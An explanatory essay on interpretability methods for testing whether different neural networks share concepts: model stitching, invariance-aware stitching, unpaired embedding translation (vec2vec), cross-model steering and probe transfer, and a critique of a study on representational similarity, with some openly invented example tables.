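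In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) produced the same effect in trained networks. They gave each handwritten digit a background colour that matched it, such as red for 0 and green for 1. One network had learned to use only the digits, and another only the colours. When they stitched the colour network into the digit network, the combination was more accurate than the digit network alone at all five places they tried. Stitching in a network trained only on plain patches of colour also worked.

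The colour networks might have passed on the shapes of the digits without using them. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained and tested a stitch on pictures of plain colours without digits. The receiver had learned to read digits in shades of grey and got 99 per cent of them right. With the colour network as sender, the combination got 100 per cent of the colours right.

They then replaced the sender with random numbers that formed a separate cluster for each category. They also stitched a network trained on photographs into one trained to recognise birdsong. The table shows the accuracy of some of these combinations and of the receiver on its own task.

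| Sender and receiver | Stitch before the first block of layers | Before the third block | Before the final layer | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into a photograph network | 5% | 97% | 100% | 76% |
| Photograph network into a birdsong network | 15% | 25% | 88% | 78% |

Smith and colleagues think the stitches worked mainly because the sender's categories formed well-separated clusters. This is plausible because if ten cluster centres are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any ten points, and training on the labels determines which points. In another experiment, Smith and colleagues stitched a network to itself and trained the stitch to label each digit as the next one up. This also worked, especially in the later layers, even though the network didn't represent a 7 as an 8.

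The noise and birdsong experiments depart from normal practice because they train the stitch on a task that the receiver never learned. But the experiment with coloured digits follows the usual procedure, and it is enough to show that a successful stitch doesn't establish a shared concept. A failed stitch isn't conclusive either, since training may have missed a good map.

It is sensible to test the combined network of A and B on images of penguins on sand and camels on ice, which it will get wrong if A passes on only information about the setting. Stitching at an early layer is also a harder test than stitching just before the output, where B contributes little more than a final readout.

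### Images that look the same to the sender

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept this criticism and propose a fix. Ordinary stitching does not account for each network's invariances, the changes to an image that the network does not respond to, so they train the stitch on images that reveal them.

Suppose again that A responds only to ice. The researchers start with random noise and adjust its pixels until A's early layers represent it almost exactly as they represent a photograph of a penguin on ice. The resulting image has whatever A responds to, but it needn't contain a penguin. They then train the stitch on such images, so that the combined network responds to them as B does on its own. B detects no penguin in them, so the stitch doesn't learn to convert A's representation of ice into B's representation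 of a penguin, and the combined network fails on real photographs. If A had responded to the animal, the artificial image would have contained the features that A uses to recognise it. B would probably have recognised them too, and the stitch would have worked.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this on image networks, one of which relied on a coloured pixel that revealed the category. The pixel network appeared highly similar to a normal network in the later layers when the two were joined by ordinary stitching. Its similarity soon fell to chance under the new method. Copies of the normal network from another seed also lost some similarity, but less. The new method greatly reduced a related problem, in which a stitch exploits clues that neither network had learned to use.

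The repair works only if we train the stitch to match B's own responses. If we train it on the correct labels instead, the artificial penguin image still has the label "penguin", and the original problem returns. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because the artificial images may be unlike anything B has seen. Networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs agreed more closely than ordinary ones, which suggests that ordinary networks are insensitive to different things even when they learn the same task. The score for A and B should therefore be compared with the score for two copies of B. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they point out that their results can't be checked against an independent measure of similarity, because none exists.

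### Translating without pairs

Both kinds of stitching rely on knowing what A and B should do with each input. A translation that works without this information is stronger evidence that their representations share a structure. For example, two maps might show the same three towns without names or compass directions. If the towns are 30, 40 and 50 kilometres apart, we can match them by their distances. This would fail if the second map arranged the towns differently, but someone who already knew the matching pairs could still draw lines between them.

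Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used this idea to translate between embedding models. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Their method, vec2vec, received a million embeddings from each of two models, but the texts were different, so there were no pairs to learn from. It trained a network to translate between the two spaces under four requirements:

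- Translated embeddings must look like real ones to another network, which learns to tell them apart.
- An embedding that passes through the shared part of the network and back into its own space must come out almost unchanged.
- A round trip from A's space to B's and back must also return to the starting point.
- The similarities between texts must survive translation.

To test a translation, Jha and colleagues took A's embedding of a new text, translated it and checked whether the closest of B's embeddings belonged to the same text. There were 8,192 candidates, or 800 for tweets, so guessing would almost never succeed. The table covers pairs of models built on different base models. All the models handle only text, except in the last row.

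| Texts or models | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia passages, as in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| Translation to or from CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions | 0–72% |

The first row is impressive because untranslated embeddings gave essentially no correct matches. The study also included pairs built on the same base model, but their untranslated embeddings already matched 99 to 100 per cent of the time, so success on those pairs adds little evidence.

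The low figures for medical records show how much the translation depends on texts being similar to those used in training. Even so, the translated records kept some of their meaning. Jha and colleagues compared each translated record with the second model's embeddings of disease descriptions and checked whether a correct description was among the ten closest. This was the case for 9 to 36 per cent of records, compared with 3 to 20 per cent without translation and 76 to 100 per cent when the second model embedded the records itself.

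Failure is as hard to interpret here as with stitching. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. For one pair of models, correct matches fell to zero when they removed any one of the components they tested or skipped tuning the settings. With 10,000 embeddings from the first model instead of a million, only 1 per cent of matches were correct, but 50,000 were enough for 81 per cent. These limits all come from Jha and colleagues' own tests, and there doesn't seem to be an independent study of where the method fails. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the translation network with linear transformations, so the translator itself can contribute less to a match.

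The success of vec2vec is also strong evidence of shared relations rather than of a shared role. If A arranged pictures by animal and B by setting, and the two arrangements happened to match, a translator trained without paired examples would still map A's penguins to B's ice. Embedding models are also an easy case, because their developers train them to place texts by meaning. The sparse autoencoders in the earlier image-model experiments never learned consistent features when only their distributions had to match.

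### Moving a concept direction

To test what a representation does in a model, we have to alter it and see how the model's behavior changes. In many language models, a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the activation space. We can estimate the direction for penguins, for example, by averaging the model's activations on texts about penguins and subtracting the average for other texts. Adding some of this direction to the activations while the model runs, which researchers call steering, should make the model behave as if penguins were more relevant.

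If A and B give the concept the same role, A's direction should also steer B. The two spaces have different axes, so we first fit a map from A's activations to B's on shared inputs that have nothing to do with penguins:

h_B ≈ M × h_A + b.

A direction is a change in the activations, so the offset b does not affect it. If the map were "double it and add 5", moving A from 3 to 4 would correspond to moving B from 11 to 13, a step of 2 whatever the offset. For a direction δ in A, we therefore add M × δ to B's activations, rescaled to a standard length so that a given strength is the same size of change in every comparison.

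A probe needs the map in the other direction. It gives A's activations a score w · h_A, so to use it on B we first have to express B's activations in A's terms. If N is the map from B to A, the score becomes

w · (N × h_B) + constant = (Nᵀw) · h_B + constant,

and Nᵀw is the probe for B. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sets out both rules. Because the maps never see texts about the concept, it argues, a transferred direction can work only if both models encode the concept along directions that the map brings together. Even then, the test concerns what the direction does in B, not whether the two representations are identical.

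Several studies have steered one language model with directions from another. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took directions for various languages from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, moved them to one with 9 billion, and counted how often the larger model answered in the chosen language when the prompt didn't request it. For some languages, the transferred direction worked about as well as the larger model's own, but for others it hardly worked at all. An average across all languages would hide this difference, so a study of a particular concept should report the result for that concept separately.

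*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes similar transfers from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. Most transferred directions had much the same effects as the originals. The map between models was computed from the vectors each model uses to score possible next tokens. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) used the same method to transfer a probe from a specialised reasoning model to a general one, fitting the map to 100,000 tokens.

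How researchers extract a direction may affect how well it transfers. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) compared two ways of steering a Gemma model with a direction from a smaller model. Steering worked better when researchers expressed the direction as a combination of features and mapped those than when they mapped the smaller model's activations directly. So if a transfer fails, it is worth trying another method before concluding that B lacks the concept.

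The Gemma pair and the Llama models each come from one developer and probably share much of their training data, so these results are weak evidence about models from different companies. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a more demanding design, comparing language models with image models as well as with one another. It fits a rotation on one set of concepts and tests it on concepts left out of the fit, with several controls. The following invented results show how to use such controls. We push B's representation of a robin towards "penguin" and ask whether the bird can fly.

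| Change to B | B answers "no" |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| B's own direction from robin to penguin | 80% |
| A's direction, mapped to B | 62% |
| A random direction of the same length | 5% |
| A's direction, through a map fitted on shuffled pairs | 6% |

Any large push can disturb a model, so the random direction shows how many answers change for no relevant reason. The shuffled map is a control because a map may send many different directions towards the few along which B varies most. After subtracting the random direction's effect from both, A's direction has (62 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 76 per cent of the effect of B's own. The result would be more convincing if the push also changed answers about swimming but not about laying eggs, which robins and penguins both do.

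Steering shows what B does when someone adds the direction. B might never use the direction under normal conditions, so we also have to test what B does when we remove it.

### Shared information that models barely use

Usama and Chang combined similarity scores, transferred probes and removal in a study of 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems, 200 each in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They recorded activations at the last token of each problem, before the model began its answer. Most comparisons used the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs.

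First, they compared hard and easy problems, and found that the models' representations were more similar on the hard ones. Average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that no more than four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. The CKA pattern held when they added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. If models converge because they represent reality correctly, we would expect the opposite result, with the most agreement on the problems they solve.

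Next, Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. They call the earlier layers pre-decision and the later ones post-decision. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models process problems similarly but work out their answers differently, so findings about input processing should carry over between models more easily than findings about reasoning.

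Finally, they tested whether the models used the information that the probes had found. A probe trained on one model predicted whether another would answer correctly 66 per cent of the time. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time. They then removed the directions that the probe relied on. For one direction w of length 1, this means replacing the activations h with

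h − (w · h)w.

If w is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 5), then w · h is 7 and the new activations are (0.8, −0.6). These score 0 along w, so they give the probe no information. Removing the component along w changed 1.5 per cent of answers on problems that all 14 models had solved. On problems that at least ten had solved, it changed 5.5 per cent on average, with a range of 3 to 7 per cent across eight models. Usama and Chang infer that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it.

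### Weak points in the study

The probe result is weak evidence that the models share anything. Its margin is about three percentage points, or 25 of the 800 problems. A probe could gain that much by detecting the type of problem, since some types are easier for most models. The paper also describes no map between the models' activation spaces, although the models differ in width and have different axes. Without one, it isn't clear what it means to use one model's probe on another.

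The removal result is even less informative about concepts such as "penguin". A model needs information about penguins to say whether they fly, but it doesn't need to know whether its answer will be right. Removing information about likely success may therefore change few answers even if the models use all their shared concepts. The 1.5 per cent figure comes from only five problems. If all 14 models took part, it would be one changed answer out of 70. The larger set consists of questions that the tested model and most others got right, and those answers are probably harder to change. Usama and Chang changed up to 63 per cent of a model's answers by switching off a single attention head, a component that selects information from other tokens. But that disturbs much more than one piece of information, so the comparison doesn't show that the removed directions were unimportant. Removing the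 same number of random directions would have been a better control.

The greater similarity between models on hard problems comes from science and popular misconceptions. The difference for common sense was only 0.007, and mathematics showed the reverse, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, which forces successful models to work alike, but they acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result. They also found that attention was spread more evenly across the text of hard problems. This could make models more alike, but it is only a correlation.

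The groups were small and the CKA scores were uncalibrated. With a participation ratio of 85 in both groups, chance alone would produce a score of about 0.43 for the hard problems and 0.38 for the easy ones. Chance adds less to scores that are already close to 1, so the difference in group size probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 0.067. But the participation ratios might differ too. The paper reports a significant permutation test of the difference between the groups, but no shuffled scores to show the level that chance produces in each.

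Neighbour overlap is better evidence here because its chance level with five neighbours is only about 0.02 in both groups. But the paper attributes the same overlap figures to five neighbours in one place and ten in another. In a follow-up with four models that had no instruction training, it also gives the gap between hard and easy problems as 0.117, although the scores of 0.962 and 0.827 differ by 0.135.

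Untrained models scored higher than trained ones (0.864 compared with 0.612), and their neighbours overlapped more. Usama and Chang take this to mean that training makes models less similar and that much of the similarity comes from their common design. But other studies found that training increases neighbour overlap. The score of 0.612 is hard to reconcile with the scores of 0.830 and 0.897 for trained models on easy and hard problems, unless it averages over different layers.

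The fall from 0.875 to 0.274 is the largest effect in the study, but its meaning is uncertain. The dividing point depends on a weak probe, and the first layer where success is predictable may not be the layer where the model decides. The last layers also prepare the next token, so two models that reason alike could still differ there if one begins its response with "The" and the other begins with the answer. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for the layers after the decision.

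The study shows that researchers can't infer use from similarity, but not that language models share concepts without using them. It also offers a design that others could improve.

### Removing penguins from both models

To test the concept itself, we can remove each model's own penguin direction, then ask both models the same questions about pictures of penguins. The table shows the percentage of answers that change, using invented numbers.

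| Question | A, penguin direction removed | A, random direction removed | B, penguin direction removed | B, random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it fly? | 45% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Does it lay eggs? | 20% | 1% | 18% | 1% |
| Is the picture in colour? | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

Both models use the penguin direction to answer the question about eggs, and neither uses it to tell whether the picture is in colour. Only A uses it to decide whether the animal can fly. B may be answering that question from a caption under the photograph, which we can check by covering the caption and repeating the test. If removing the direction then changes B's answers about flying, B can use the concept as A does but normally relies on the caption.

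If removing the direction has only a small effect, the model may still use the concept, because the same information may be present in other directions, layers or tokens. After removing the direction, we should train a new probe on the remaining activations. If the new probe can still recognise penguins, we also have to remove the directions it relies on, both at this layer and at every later one, before concluding that B answers without the concept.
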